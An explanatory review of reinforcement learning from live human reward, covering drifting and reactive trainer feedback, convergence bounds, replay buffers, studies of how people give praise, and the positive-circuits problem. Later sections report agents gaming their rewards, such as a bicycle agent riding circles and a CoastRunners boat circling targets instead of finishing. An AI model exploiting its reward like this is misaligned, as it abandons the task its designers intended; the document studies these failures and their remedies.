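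When the noise and the rate of change are unknown, Khodadadian suggests running several copies of the estimator with step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and giving more weight to the copies that have been more accurate. Measuring their accuracy requires an extra unbiased observation of the current value at every step. This observation is hard to get with a live trainer because it would mean measuring what the trainer's current reactions would add up to over all future steps, which is the quantity the agent is trying to learn.

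### Feedback that reacts to the agent

Now suppose the person gives a reward of 0.2 for waiting, but only while the agent prefers to finish. They might think an agent that already prefers waiting needs no more encouragement, and real trainers' feedback often depends on how the agent is behaving.

While the estimate for waiting is below 1, the agent prefers to finish, so an exploratory wait earns the bonus. The target is then 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, so the estimate rises. Once it passes 1, the agent prefers to wait and the bonus stops. The target is then 0.9 times the estimate itself, so the estimate falls. These updates keep pushing the estimate back towards 1 instead of the true value of 0.9.

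With a constant step size of 0.1 and a starting estimate of 0.9, the estimate passes 1 on the seventh wait. From then on it rises on one wait and falls on the next, eventually moving between about 0.999 and 1.009. With shrinking steps, the swings get smaller and the estimate settles at 1. That is still the wrong value, and checking only whether the estimates had stopped moving would not reveal the error.

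The value is 1 because, in the long run, the agent receives the bonus on half of its waits. That averages 0.1 per wait, exactly the threshold at which waiting and finishing tie. A larger bonus leads to the same average. If the bonus is 0.5, each one raises the estimate about four times as much as a wait without a bonus lowers it, so the trainer ends up giving it on one wait in five. With any bonus above 0.1, the trainer's rule cancels the agent's preference and keeps the two actions tied.

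A larger bonus makes the agent delay finishing for longer. With a bonus of 0.2, each exploratory wait typically leads to one more wait before the agent finishes, so the true return from the state where it explored is 0.81 instead of the 0.9 it would get by finishing right after the exploratory wait. With a bonus of 0.5, about four more waits follow and the return drops to about 0.59. Without exploration, an agent that initially prefers to finish never collects the bonus.

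In principle, adding the agent's own estimates to the state would make the reward fixed again, because the bonus would then depend only on the state and action. Bahrpeyma discusses this approach for shaping that depends on the learner's value function, but doubts that it is practical because the enlarged state space is enormous and specific to each learner. A guarantee about the best policy in that larger problem also doesn't apply to the original task.

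### What theorems about changing environments guarantee

In *ε-MDPs*, Szita, Takács and Lörincz (2002) studied Q-learning in an environment whose transition probabilities may keep changing but always stay within a distance ε of a fixed base environment. They explain in the section *MDPs in Varying Environments* that when the update rule differs from step to step, there may be no table of values that every update would leave unchanged. The most one can expect is for the estimates to end up close to the base environment's values, rather than converge to them exactly.

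The theorem under the heading *Q-learning in Generalized ε-MDPs* limits the final error to at most 2γMε/(1 − γ), where M is the difference between the highest and lowest optimal Q-values. It assumes that the average reward for each state and action is fixed. It would therefore apply to a robot whose wheels slip a little more on some days than on others, but not to a trainer whose feedback changes as they lose interest.

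Csáji and Monostori extended the theory to changing rewards. In their model, rewards may vary forever as long as they eventually stay within δ of a fixed base reward. If the transitions are fixed, Q-learning ends up within

4δ/(1 − γ)²

of the base values. Individual rewards can also be random if their variance is finite. Taking the environment reward as the base, δ is the largest average human reward that persists in the long run.

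For δ = 0.2 and γ = 0.9 the bound is 80, which is useless in a problem whose true values are 0.9 and 1. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound when only the reward changes and no single reaction is larger than δ. It uses a second table that goes through the same experience as the agent's, but with a human reward of +δ at every step. If the two tables start out equal, no entry in the second can fall below the matching entry in the first, because both the reward and the next-state estimate in its target are at least as high. Under Watkins and Dayan's conditions, the second table converges to the values for a steady bonus of δ, which are at most δ/(1 − γ) above the true ones. A third table, with −δ at every step, limits how far the agent's estimates can end up below the true values by the same amount. For the same δ and γ, the final error is therefore at most 2.0, whether the trainer drifts,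 leaves or reacts to the agent.

In the long run, changing feedback cannot push the estimates further than steady feedback of the same size could. If a trainer gives a reward between 0 and 0.2 per wait, the estimate for waiting ends up somewhere between 0.9 and 2.0. However, it may keep changing within that range forever, and the range includes 1, the threshold where the policy changes.

Csáji and Monostori constructed an example showing that other kinds of update can do much worse. Two update rules alternate, one with a correct value of 1 and the other with a correct value of −1. Each moves any estimate closer to its own correct value but overshoots it. Starting from 0, the estimate moves to 1.9, then −3.61, then about 5.15, and eventually swings between roughly −19 and 19. Q-learning with changing rewards can't overshoot like this, because its step size is at most 1 and a higher estimate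 never produces a lower target.

If the trainer leaves for good, the long-run δ is 0, and Csáji and Monostori's theorem guarantees that the estimates converge to the true values as long as the agent keeps trying every action. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) also derives convergence when the error in a changing environment is bounded and shrinks over time, which would also cover human reward that designers deliberately fade out. But Csáji and Monostori's theorem doesn't limit how long convergence takes, so it still holds for an agent that keeps waiting until visit 1,024N.

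Their experiments don't show how agents cope with drift either. They tested a related algorithm, SARSA, on 1,000 random grid worlds for each setting, with rewards of −5 for a step, −100 for a mine and +100 for the goal. With fixed rewards and transitions, the agents' average reward was 55.5 per episode. When they shifted each reward by a random amount of up to 50, the average fell to 42.7, and with shifts of up to 100 it fell to 6.8. But they drew a new shift at every step, which is closer to noise around a steady average than to a trainer whose standards change.

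A large upper bound of this kind doesn't show that the actual error is large. *Distributed Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used data from Chicago to calculate a bound of 12,828 on how far the values of a fixed traffic model could be from those of a changing city. The paper treats the size of this bound as evidence that the agent needs to track changes, which may well be true but doesn't follow from the bound alone.

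Value estimates can also converge when the feedback never stops changing, if it changes in a regular pattern. Amiri and Magnússon (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, studied environments that switch at random among a few hidden modes, with fixed probabilities. They prove that Q-learning converges to the values of an averaged environment if the agent explores with a fixed policy. If a trainer switches moods this way, and gives a bonus of 0.2 per wait when attentive and nothing when distracted, the estimate for waiting settles at the value for the average bonus, as it does with occasional feedback. That value is wrong for both moods. The result also requires the moods to change independently of the agent, so it doesn't apply to the reactive trainer. Amiri and Magnússon add that if an environment can change arbitrarily, learning its best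 policy is impossible.

With shrinking step sizes, an agent can follow a target that never stops moving only if the movement slows down enough. Walton (2020), in *An Adiabatic Theorem for Policy Tracking with TD-learning*, proved this for changing transition probabilities. If the step sizes shrink like 1/√t, changes that shrink like 1/t are slow enough, even though their total can grow without limit. The drift example suggests the same rule for rewards. The lag there equals the movement per step divided by α(1 − γ), so it grows if the feedback changes at a constant rate while α shrinks.

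### Old praise in replay buffers

Many modern agents keep a *replay buffer*, which records the state, action, reward and next state of past steps. They train repeatedly on random samples from this buffer. This makes better use of data, but it also preserves feedback that the trainer would no longer give.

Suppose a buffer holds the agent's last 1,000 waits, all with the 0.2 bonus. When the trainer leaves, each new wait replaces the oldest one. After 69 waits, 93% of the records still contain the bonus. Even if the agent retrains thoroughly on the buffer after every wait, it stops preferring to wait only after 500 waits, when new experience has replaced half of the records and the average bonus has fallen to 0.1. With a buffer of a million records, a common size in deep reinforcement learning, this would take 500,000 waits.

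Storing R and H separately would let the software delete or recalculate outdated praise. Recalculating raises other problems, which Bahrpeyma examines for potential-based shaping. In this method, the added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is γ times the potential of s′, minus the potential of s. If the potentials change during training, the theory requires using the potential of s when the agent leaves s and the potential of s′ when it arrives at s′.

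If the departure potential was 1 and the arrival potential was 2 when the agent made the move, then with γ = 0.9 the added reward was 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. Later, both potentials double. The software could leave the stored 0.8 alone, or recalculate with both new potentials and get 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6. If it updates only the arrival potential, it gets 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6, which mixes old and new potentials and loses the mathematical guarantee.

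Bahrpeyma argues that discussions of replay tend to run together three separate requirements:

- Correct pairing: the departure and arrival potentials come from the right versions.
- Faithful storage: the record contains the added reward that the agent actually received.
- A stationary target: the values the agent is learning don't drift for reasons unrelated to its own errors.

Meeting two of these conditions doesn't ensure the third. Keeping the original 0.8 satisfies correct pairing and faithful storage, but a random sample from the buffer mixes rewards from many versions of the potential. The target therefore still moves as the mixture changes.

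| How the software handles old records | Correct pairing | Faithful storage | Stationary target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original potentials | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recalculate both potentials | Valid for the current potential, but not the original sequence | No | No |
| Freeze the potentials for a period, then empty or reweight the buffer | Approximately, within each period | Approximately, within each period | Approximately, within each period |
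| Limit how fast the potentials change | Exact only with the original potentials; otherwise limited error | Limited error | Limited drift |

Freezing the potentials reduces the data reuse that makes a buffer worthwhile. It also works only if the rest of the system follows the same schedule. For example, many deep learning agents compute their targets with a second network that they update only occasionally, and that network can carry old values into the new period.

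The pairing requirement doesn't apply to ordinary praise that isn't derived from potentials, but the other two requirements still matter. Even an accurate record of last week's praise may be a poor guide to what the trainer would reward today. Agents that learn only from fresh experience avoid this storage problem, but changing feedback still changes the values they are trying to learn.

Bahrpeyma's August 2026 review found no controlled study that isolates these trade-offs in replay, and no general rule for how fast a shaping reward may change, so designers choose the speed by trial and error. Khodadadian's bound, published two months later, links the rate of change to accuracy for an agent that evaluates a fixed policy and can sample every state in a simulator. But an agent learning from a live trainer usually changes its policy as it learns and sees only the states it visits.

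## How people give reward and punishment in practice

The proofs so far represent a trainer by a single number, h(s, a), the average human reward for an action in a state. Real trainers depart from this in four ways: their reactions are noisy, they have fixed biases that pull the average away from what the task rewards, their standards may drift, and they react to how well the learner is doing.

The evidence for noise and for a bias towards praise is good, although most of the studies are small. One careful experiment shows that people react to the learner, and several observations are consistent with this. Drift is harder to establish because the agent's behavior changes at the same time as the trainer's judgment changes, and only one of the studies below separates the two.

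### A tilt towards praise

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie was an ordinary Q-learning agent in a kitchen with about 10,000 states. It had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. At any moment, participants could drag the mouse up or down to send a reward between −1 and 1. They earned $5 to $10 depending on how well Sophie then baked alone, and all but one taught it the task.

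On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive. Most participants gave more praise than blame even in the first quarter of training, well before the agent, Sophie, behaved correctly, so the praise she deserved for improving can't fully explain the imbalance. Some told the researchers they thought she would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people may have stopped giving blame because a Q-learning agent doesn't visibly respond to it.

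Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar figure in Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. Ten students with no machine learning experience judged the car's actions with a yes or a no. On average, 66.22% of their judgments were positive, and individuals ranged from 57.14% to 100%. Bignold and colleagues count anything above 50% as bias, which is right only if the car acts correctly half the time. The size of the praise is a clearer problem, because each yes added 1 to a reward of −1 per step. A praised step therefore had a net reward of 0, which gave the agent less reason to finish quickly.

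In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025), 14 people watched recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy. Half the recordings showed successes and half showed clear failures, so the feedback can be compared with how good the behavior really was. Participants could press a key for praise or blame at any point. They gave an average of 1.71 positive reactions for each negative one when the robot had a plain face, and 2.65 when it had a cuter face with larger eyes. That difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.061), so cuteness may not matter. Averaging ratios also exaggerates the tilt toward praise, since one person with a ratio of 2 and another with a ratio of 1/2 average 1.25 rather than 1.

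The bias can persist even when the agent performs very badly. Eggers and colleagues cite an experiment by Knox and Stone in which 17% of participants kept praising an agent that was playing Tetris terribly.

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* describes some trainers who reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, others who mostly punish, and others who hardly respond. Because trainers' biases differ, designers can't correct them by subtracting the same amount from everyone's feedback. If one person's bias stays fixed, the agent's estimates still converge, but to the wrong values.

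### Feedback on the wrong action

Sophie's trainers could also click on an object to show that a reward was about it. The instructions described all rewards as feedback, so trainers should have clicked on the object Sophie had just used. Eight people did this for fewer than half of their object-specific rewards.

Thomaz and colleagues then looked at a case with only one sensible interpretation. If Sophie is facing the shelf and someone rewards an empty bowl or tray still sitting on it, they must be telling her to pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 participants gave such rewards. But Q-learning cannot represent a hint about the next action, so it credits the reward to Sophie's last action.

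People also give feedback late. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites a typical delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds between an event and a person's reaction to it. The robot in that study chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so a reaction would arrive about 6 to 24 actions late. Software can assign the feedback to an earlier action, but a fixed correction is exact only if the delay is always the same.

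Delay may make feedback less accurate even when the agent acts slowly. In the Mountain Car study, participants had half a second to respond to each step. Another ten students recommended the car's next action instead of judging its last one, and their advice was almost twice as accurate. Bignold and colleagues suspect that late feedback explains much of the gap. The best action in Mountain Car usually stays the same for many steps, so a late recommendation is often still correct. A late "no" may be applied to a different action, because an untrained agent keeps changing what it does. The recommendations were least accurate where the best action changes, which fits this explanation, but the researchers did not compare different delays.

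A constant delay can also make a consistent trainer's feedback change over time. In the three-square corridor, suppose a trainer gives +1 for every step forward, always one action late. If the robot steps from A to B and then waits, the praise for the step is credited to the wait. A second wait gets no reward. If the robot chooses to wait on half its turns on B, its average human reward for waiting there is 0.5. If it learns to wait on only one turn in ten, the average rises to 0.9, although the trainer still follows the same rule.

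Asking people for more feedback doesn't fix mistakes of this kind. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists correctness and timing as key considerations for feedback quality, and notes that giving more feedback takes people more effort.

### How often people agree with themselves

To measure noise in a person's feedback, researchers need to show that person the same behavior twice. Yu, Aronson and colleagues did this in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* (2023) with 90 online workers, who watched 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. The second hundred clips were identical to the first hundred, but nobody told the participants. Half of them rated each clip as good or bad, and the other half rated it from 0 to 10.

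The table shows how often people gave the same clip the same rating. The last column shows the agreement expected from someone who picks every answer at random with equal probability.

| Type of rating | Average self-agreement | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10, within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10, within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

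People changed about one judgment in four, even though the task was simple and had only two possible answers. Yu and colleagues conclude that numerical ratings are about as consistent as good-or-bad ratings if small mismatches don't count. A tolerance of 2 points is generous, but random numerical ratings would still agree less often than random good-or-bad ratings, which supports their conclusion.

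Inconsistent ratings can still be useful. Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's ratings and scored the agents by the task's own reward, which could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained on the raw numbers scored about 0.9 points lower on average than agents trained on good-or-bad ratings. When the researchers first sorted each person's numbers into positive and negative groups and rescaled them, the agents scored 4.22 points higher than those trained on good-or-bad ratings.

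People also disagree with each other. The average participant's pattern of ratings differed significantly from those of 58% of the others among people who gave good-or-bad ratings, and from those of 84% among people who gave numbers. If several trainers take turns, the average feedback may therefore change suddenly at each handover, even if each trainer is consistent.

In a user study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated recorded segments of an agent's behavior, and they often gave different ratings to segments that had earned similar returns from the environment. These differences may reflect a consistent bias rather than noise. For example, two segments can earn the same return while one looks clumsier, and a person who consistently marks down clumsiness has a fixed bias relative to the environment reward.

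### Whether standards drift

The repeated clips also provide the best evidence of drift. The recorded robot couldn't learn between the first hundred clips and the second, so any change came from the person.

Yu and colleagues report that 74 of 90 participants changed their average rating by more than 0.5 on the ten-point scale, or by more than 5 percentage points for good-or-bad ratings. Of these, 48 became more positive and 26 more negative. This count exaggerates the drift because noise alone can produce such changes. For example, a person who randomly changes 24 of 100 good-or-bad ratings has about a 30% chance of shifting their average by more than 5 percentage points.

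The researchers' significance tests are more reliable. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a significant change in 15 of the 45 people who gave good-or-bad ratings and in 27 of the 45 who gave numbers. The study took about half an hour and people saw each clip only twice, so it's unclear whether their standards would have kept changing or settled once they got used to the task.

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) looked for drift in how people rate an agent during live training. They suspected that trainers reward exploration at first but later expect the agent to head for the goal. They reanalyzed data from the GUIDE study, in which each person gave feedback for five minutes in a bowling game and ten minutes in each of two search tasks. They used an image model to place similar stretches of behavior close together on a map, then colored each point by its rating. Neighboring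 points often had very different ratings in the search tasks, though this was less obvious in bowling.

These maps show that the ratings were inconsistent, but not why. The colors represent the ratings, not when people gave them, so random noise or details that the image model missed could produce the same picture. Ji and Chen also trained reward models by comparing only ratings from the same five-second window. With high-quality feedback, this worked better than predicting the raw ratings, as expected if people's standards are steady for a few seconds but change over minutes. But the method also creates more training data, because the ten ratings in a window form 45 pairs, so the improvement isn't clear evidence that standards drift.

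### Whether people give less feedback over time

The longest record comes from Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001), who studied Cobot, a software agent in LambdaMOO, an online community where people interacted through text. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as suggesting a topic, introducing two users or staying silent. Users could reward or punish it, and the software also counted playful commands such as "hug" and "spank" as weaker feedback. Over five months in 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received feedback 3,171 times from 254 users, or about once for every 20 actions. Most users gave very little feedback, but one, User M, gave it 594 times.

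Cobot had no separate environment reward, so the study can't show whether its estimates matched the true returns. It does show how feedback can change over several months. The average reward per action fell, which would normally mean that an agent is getting worse. Isbell and colleagues give two other explanations, one of which is that users may have grown bored with behavior they had enjoyed when it was new. The researchers consider this common in LambdaMOO but hard to quantify.

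The other explanation, which has stronger evidence, is that satisfied users stop responding. User M liked "roll calls", a word game in which users take turns agreeing with a statement. The policy that Cobot learned for User M chose roll calls with probability 0.99, but User M's feedback still became less frequent. The total amount of feedback, praise and blame combined, also fell, so the decline wasn't simply a shift from praise to blame.

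MacGlashan and colleagues point out that several earlier studies found the same tapering of feedback, but that tired trainers would produce it too. Separating fatigue from a reaction to the agent's changing behavior would require an agent whose behavior stays the same and trainers who are free to stop responding. Yu and colleagues kept the behavior the same, but participants had to rate every clip.

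Feedback doesn't always taper off. Sophie's trainers gave increasingly more rewards per action over the first three quarters of a session, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected a decline. The average over the whole session was 0.77 rewards per action, and by the third quarter many trainers were giving about one reward per action or more. In interviews, trainers said they had realized at some point that their feedback was helping, even though Sophie showed no immediate response.

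Either trend changes the average human reward for an action, even if each reaction stays the same size.

### The same action, judged differently

MacGlashan and colleagues designed an experiment to test directly whether feedback depends on the learner's current behavior. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market, to train a virtual dog on a grid. The dog was supposed to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green squares. It could behave in three ways:

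- A bad dog walked straight through the green squares.
- An alright dog avoided them but took a detour, starting with a step to the left.
- A good dog took the shortest route that avoided them.

The researchers told participants that earlier training had already made their dog bad, alright or good, and showed them examples of all three. Participants then watched three episodes and rated every step with a slider that started in the middle each time. Its labels ranged from a mild electric shock and scolding to praise and treats, and the software recorded each rating as a number from −50 to 50.

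The researchers fixed the dog's behavior in advance, so the ratings had no effect on it. In the first two episodes, one group saw a bad dog, another saw an alright dog and a third saw a good dog. In the third episode, every dog took the alright route. The researchers compared the ratings for the first step of that episode, when all the dogs were in the same place and made the same move.

| First two episodes | Third episode | Mean rating of the first step | Median | Standard deviation |
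|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Alright (improving) | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | Alright (steady) | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | Alright (getting worse) | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad before and to punish it otherwise. Ratings were significantly above zero for the improving dog and significantly below zero for the other two. The improving group differed significantly from each of the other groups (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other. Ratings for the improving dog had a median of 24 but a mean of only 9.8, so some people must have punished even that dog.

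This is strong evidence against treating human feedback as a fixed function of state and action, because the ratings differed in sign for the same state and action. But it comes from one step of one simple task, and people may have been comparing the dog with what they had just seen rather than thinking about its policy. The distinction makes little difference to an agent that learns from the ratings, because the average reward for the step depends on the agent's earlier behavior either way.

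MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that people's feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action is than the agent's current average behavior in that state. In the wait-or-finish problem, an agent that always waits earns nothing, so finishing has an advantage of 1. Once the agent always finishes, its return is 1 and the advantage of finishing falls to 0. A trainer who followed this rule would praise finishing at first and stop praising it once the agent had learned to finish.

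The advantage explains why ratings in the dog experiment rose when the dog improved, but it doesn't explain all of the ratings. In the steady group, the dog did what it had always done, so the advantage of its first step was zero, yet people gave that step the most negative average rating. They may have been judging it partly against the shortest route, and they may also have been annoyed that the dog was repeating a mistake they had already punished.

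Professional trainers sometimes vary their feedback on purpose. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, behavior analysts learn to reduce praise as a good habit forms, to give stronger feedback for bigger improvements, and to reward an imperfect action while it is an improvement but punish it later. To be more consistent, trainers would have to give up techniques that work well with animals.

People adapt to human learners too. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people played ten games each, with one person teaching the other through written messages. Teachers began by describing what to do differently, but as the learner's score improved, they switched to evaluating the learner's performance. The change was in the type of message rather than in whether it was positive or negative, so it supports the dog experiment only indirectly. But if a system counts only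 evaluations as reward, such a teacher will seem to give more reward as the learner gets better.

### Experts who write the reward in advance

A reward function that someone writes before training can still be wrong, even though it can't drift, arrive late or react to the learner. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students. The participants designed reward functions instead of giving live feedback, so the study shows what fixed bias can do without those other problems.

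The participants had an hour to train an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and its score was the number of steps on which it wasn't hungry. Participants wrote a reward function by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They could have used the score itself as the reward, which the available algorithms could learn from, but 97% added shaping.

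In the end, 53% of participants submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout of the grid, the best policy for the function was not the best policy for the score. Of the submitted functions, 83% worked when the food and water were in neighboring corners, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners.

Booth and colleagues trace many of these errors to how participants thought about reward. While working, 83% described ranking the four conditions from best to worst, and only 30% mentioned that the agent would add up the rewards over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 per step. The agent never eats, so it scores nothing on the task.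 Booth and colleagues note that Knox and Stone had also found that non-experts giving feedback to an agent judged each action by itself and largely ignored what the rewards would add up to.

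## Why praise that is summed over time can reward going in circles

People who reward an agent often overlook that it will add up the rewards. When a person tells an agent that an action was good, they have often already considered its consequences. An agent that adds up future praise then counts those consequences again.

### Counting the consequences twice

Suppose a perfectly informed trainer rates each action in the three-square corridor by its true value. A robot that took the highest-rated action on each square would go straight to the dock.

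Suppose a Q-learning agent receives these ratings as reward, with γ = 0.9. Going straight from A to the dock is worth 8.1 + 0.9 × 9 + 0.81 × 10 = 24.3, three times the true return, because each of the three ratings already includes the whole reward for docking. The error for waiting is much larger. Each wait at C earns 9, so waiting there forever is worth 90, while docking is worth 10. The robot therefore walks to C and waits there, one step from the dock. If it also receives the environment's reward of 10, docking is still worth only 20.

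Real trainers don't know the true values, but their feedback seems to measure how good an action is. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) cites a 2015 study by Ho, Littman and colleagues in which people's feedback often reflected how good an action was compared with the best one available. An agent that treated this feedback as reward could learn to stay in states where the environment gives no reward.

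In theory, such feedback is safe if the trainer rates each action by how far it falls short of the best one. The best action then gets 0 and every worse action gets a negative number, so no sequence of actions can earn more than the best policy does. Marklund and colleagues credit this observation to a 2024 paper by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who also found that agents did badly in several tasks when the learned ratings were only approximately right.

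Even a slight bias towards praise can reward an agent for never finishing its task. In the wait-or-finish problem, these ratings would be 0 for finishing and −0.1 for waiting. If a trainer adds 0.2 to both, finishing gets 0.2 and waiting gets 0.1. The trainer still rates finishing higher, but with γ = 0.9, waiting forever is now worth 1.0, five times as much as finishing.

### Loops that pay

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone named this the positive circuits problem. A *positive circuit* is a sequence of actions that returns the agent to its starting state and earns more praise than blame in total. Waiting in place is the simplest case, and walking around a block is another.

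The problem is worst in *episodic* tasks, which end when the agent reaches the goal, because the agent can repeat a circuit indefinitely but reach the goal only once. With γ = 1, a positive circuit has an infinite return, so no finite reward for reaching the goal can match it. With γ = 0.99, the return is finite but may still exceed what the trainer gives along the whole route to the goal.

In the classic example, designers wrote the reward in advance. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, earning reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the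 way back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace well-known failures of this kind to rewards that don't come from a potential. A reward based on a potential would have made each lap's gains and losses cancel.

A game's own score can also reward going in circles. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could keep scoring without finishing the race, by circling and hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared.

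Human trainers can create a positive circuit without such an obvious mistake, because they tend to give more praise than blame. Knox and Stone added up the feedback from 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or Mountain Car. Forty-five gave more praise than blame, and the other gave equal amounts. When most steps earn praise, the feedback around at least one loop probably adds up to a positive total.

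### Experiments with different discount factors

Designers of earlier systems had mostly avoided the problem, apparently without noticing it, by discounting future reward heavily. Programmers who write their own reward rarely choose a discount factor below 0.9. But when Knox and Stone checked earlier work on human reward, partly by emailing the researchers, they found much lower discount factors, such as 0.7 for Cobot and 0.75 for Sophie. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so the agent gave praise one second away 13% of its full weight.

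They then compared discount factors in two experiments. In both, the agent's only reward was a learned prediction of a trainer's feedback, so the results concern only the policy. Adding an environment reward could stop some loops. In the usual version of Mountain Car, for example, each step gives a reward of −1, so a loop would add to the total reward only if praise averaged more than 1 per step.

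The first experiment used feedback from 19 people who had already trained TAMER agents on Mountain Car. Knox and Stone froze the model of each person's feedback and trained new agents on it with 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. The agents had 4,000 episodes to learn, each with at most 400 steps.

With γ = 1, the agents for all 19 models ended up with the worst possible score, using all 400 steps without reaching the top of the hill. With γ = 0.99, this happened for 18 of the 19. The agents were still good at collecting predicted praise, and for every model they collected more per episode with γ = 1 than with γ = 0. With γ = 1, they typically drove well at first and then suddenly got worse. Knox and Stone watched five of them, and each repeated roughly the same circuit until time ran out.

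The people in this experiment had trained an agent that considers only immediate praise, and they might have treated a more far-sighted agent differently. In the second experiment, each person therefore trained an agent that already used the discount factor being tested. Forty-two online workers taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. They pressed one key to give +1 and another to give −1. The software recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per step, so the robot nearly always followed the best policy for the feedback it had received. Any failure was therefore due to the goal it was pursuing, not slow learning. Training stopped once the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

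Knox and Stone show the success rates only in a bar chart, but their significance tests fit the following numbers of robots that reached the water all five times:

| Discount factor | Robots that succeeded all five times |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.7 | 7 of 8 |
| 0.9 | 5 of 10 |
| 1 | 1 of 7 |

They report no such test for the seven robots with γ = 0.99. The groups are small, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between 0 and 1 (p = 0.0006).

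For each discount factor (γ), every robot that never found the water had received a higher ratio of praise to blame than any robot that did. The higher the discount factor, the less praise it took to cause failure. Some trainers seem to have adapted. With γ = 0, every trainer gave more praise than blame, but with γ = 0.99 or 1, most gave more blame. One trainer whose robot had γ = 0.9 reported that it hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked.

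Trainers often created loops by accident. At the end of training, 35 of the 42 models of human feedback contained a positive circuit, including half of the models from people who had given more blame than praise.

### What heavy discounting gives up

Knox and Stone's first remedy was a very low discount factor. With γ = 0, the agent ignores all reward after the current step, so it gains nothing by repeating a loop and behaves like a TAMER agent.

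A discount factor somewhat above 0 may also be safe. If a loop earns x per step and finishing at once earns g, repeating the loop forever is worth x/(1 − γ), which exceeds g only if γ > 1 − x/g. For the generous trainer who gives 0.1 for waiting and 0.2 for finishing, the limit is 0.5. Designers can't calculate this limit in advance because it depends on how generous the trainer turns out to be.

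The drawback of setting γ to 0 is that the agent's value for an action predicts only the immediate reward, not the long-term return. If the designers also add the environment's reward, the 10 for reaching the dock affects the robot's choice at C but not at A or B. On those squares, the robot depends entirely on the trainer's foresight. If the trainer mistakenly prefers a detour, the robot will keep taking it no matter how often it reaches the dock.

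Knox and Stone add that such a trainer has to micromanage the agent, because the trainer can use feedback to teach it what to do in each state but not what the task's goal is. A far-sighted agent could learn from a reward of +1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. It might then find a route the trainer doesn't know, or a new one if the old route is blocked.

### Letting the praise continue after the goal

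A far-sighted agent avoids the goal in an episodic task because reaching it ends the praise. Knox and Stone tried to remove this incentive in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013). The software still moved the robot back to the start whenever it reached the water, but the robot now treated this as an ordinary step in a *continuing* task, which never ends. Praise from the next round therefore counted in favor of finishing the current one.

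In the wait-or-finish problem, the generous trainer would no longer do harm. An agent that returns to the same choice after finishing can earn 0.2 repeatedly, which is worth 2.0 when γ is 0.9, while waiting forever is still worth only 1.0. The trainer's extra 0.2 is a constant bonus, which can't change the best policy in a task that never ends.

Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form with 107 trainers. With γ = 0.9, 14 of 20 robots reached the water all five times. With γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 did, the highest rate in the experiment. Only 12 of 23 did with γ = 1, as expected, because an undiscounted sum over an endless task may be infinite. Knox and Stone say this was the first time live human feedback had successfully trained an agent that looked far ahead.

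Comparing these results with the episodic experiment is risky because the two took place at different times and may have attracted different kinds of people. In a fairer test, Knox and Stone later randomly assigned people to the episodic or the continuing version, both with γ = 0.99, and added a pit that was closer than the water. With software that recalculated every square, robots in the continuing version were much more likely to reach the water ten times (p < 0.0001, with 15 and 16 trainers). The pit also ruled out giving only blame, a trick that can work in episodic tasks, because a robot trained this way would head for the pit to end the episode sooner.

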